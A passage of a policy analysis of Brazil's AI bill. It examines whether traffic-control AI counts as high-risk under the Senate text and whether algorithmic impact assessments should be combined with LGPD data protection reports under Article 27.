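Under the 2023 text, AI used as a safety device in traffic control was high-risk without further conditions. The Senate's text requires that the system pose a significant risk to people's physical safety and of interrupting essential services, "in an illicit or abusive manner", and that it be decisive for the result or operation. An ordinary software fault can be dangerous without being illicit or abusive. Read strictly, these conditions could exempt the system from an impact assessment, leaving it with neither that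 nor a data protection report. That would be a poor result, since the bill itself gives traffic control as an example of critical infrastructure.

If the system counts as high-risk, the city, as a public body, must stop using it unless the city can eliminate or substantially reduce the risks that the assessment identifies. Residents would have good reason to read the conclusions, but the city could reasonably withhold details that would help someone disrupt the lights. The bill's exception for industrial and commercial secrets does not address that risk. Its database clause helps a little by referring to Brazil's Access to Information Law, which allows public bodies to restrict information whose release would endanger public safety.

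If the city also added cameras that read number plates, it would be processing personal data and might need an LGPD report too. That report would cover who can see the plates and for how long, but the timing of the pedestrian lights would still belong in the impact assessment.

### One document or two

With a combined document, the employer using the hiring tool would describe the system once and use the same discrimination tests for both purposes. This could save a good deal of work for a small company with one lawyer and no compliance department. The employer would also be less likely to give two regulators different accounts of the same product.

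The objection is that the assessment would become an extra chapter of the LGPD report. Many companies already have staff and forms for data protection and would naturally use them for the new assessment. If the form begins with questions about which personal data the company processes, the people filling it in will focus on consent, storage and security. They might cover those topics thoroughly but write very little about unfair rankings, which would be an afterthought in the form.

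Article 27 does not remove this danger, since it permits joint work without describing the result. It also leaves open how to submit and publish a combined file. The assessment goes to a sector authority and its conclusions are public, while the LGPD report goes to the ANPD on request and usually stays private. A company could treat the whole combined file as confidential unless the regulations specify which parts to publish.

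Article 27 also applies only if the organisation preparing the assessment must itself prepare an LGPD report. For the hiring tool, the employer rather than the software firm may have to prepare that report, although the firm has most of the technical evidence. The two companies would still have to exchange documents.

It is worth allowing the company to prepare the two documents together, but each should keep its own risk analysis and conclusions. The company could use the same system description, data inventory and relevant test results in both, then publish the impact assessment's conclusions separately. Regulators should also issue an assessment form that can be completed without an LGPD report, because the traffic-light engineers would have no personal data to enter.
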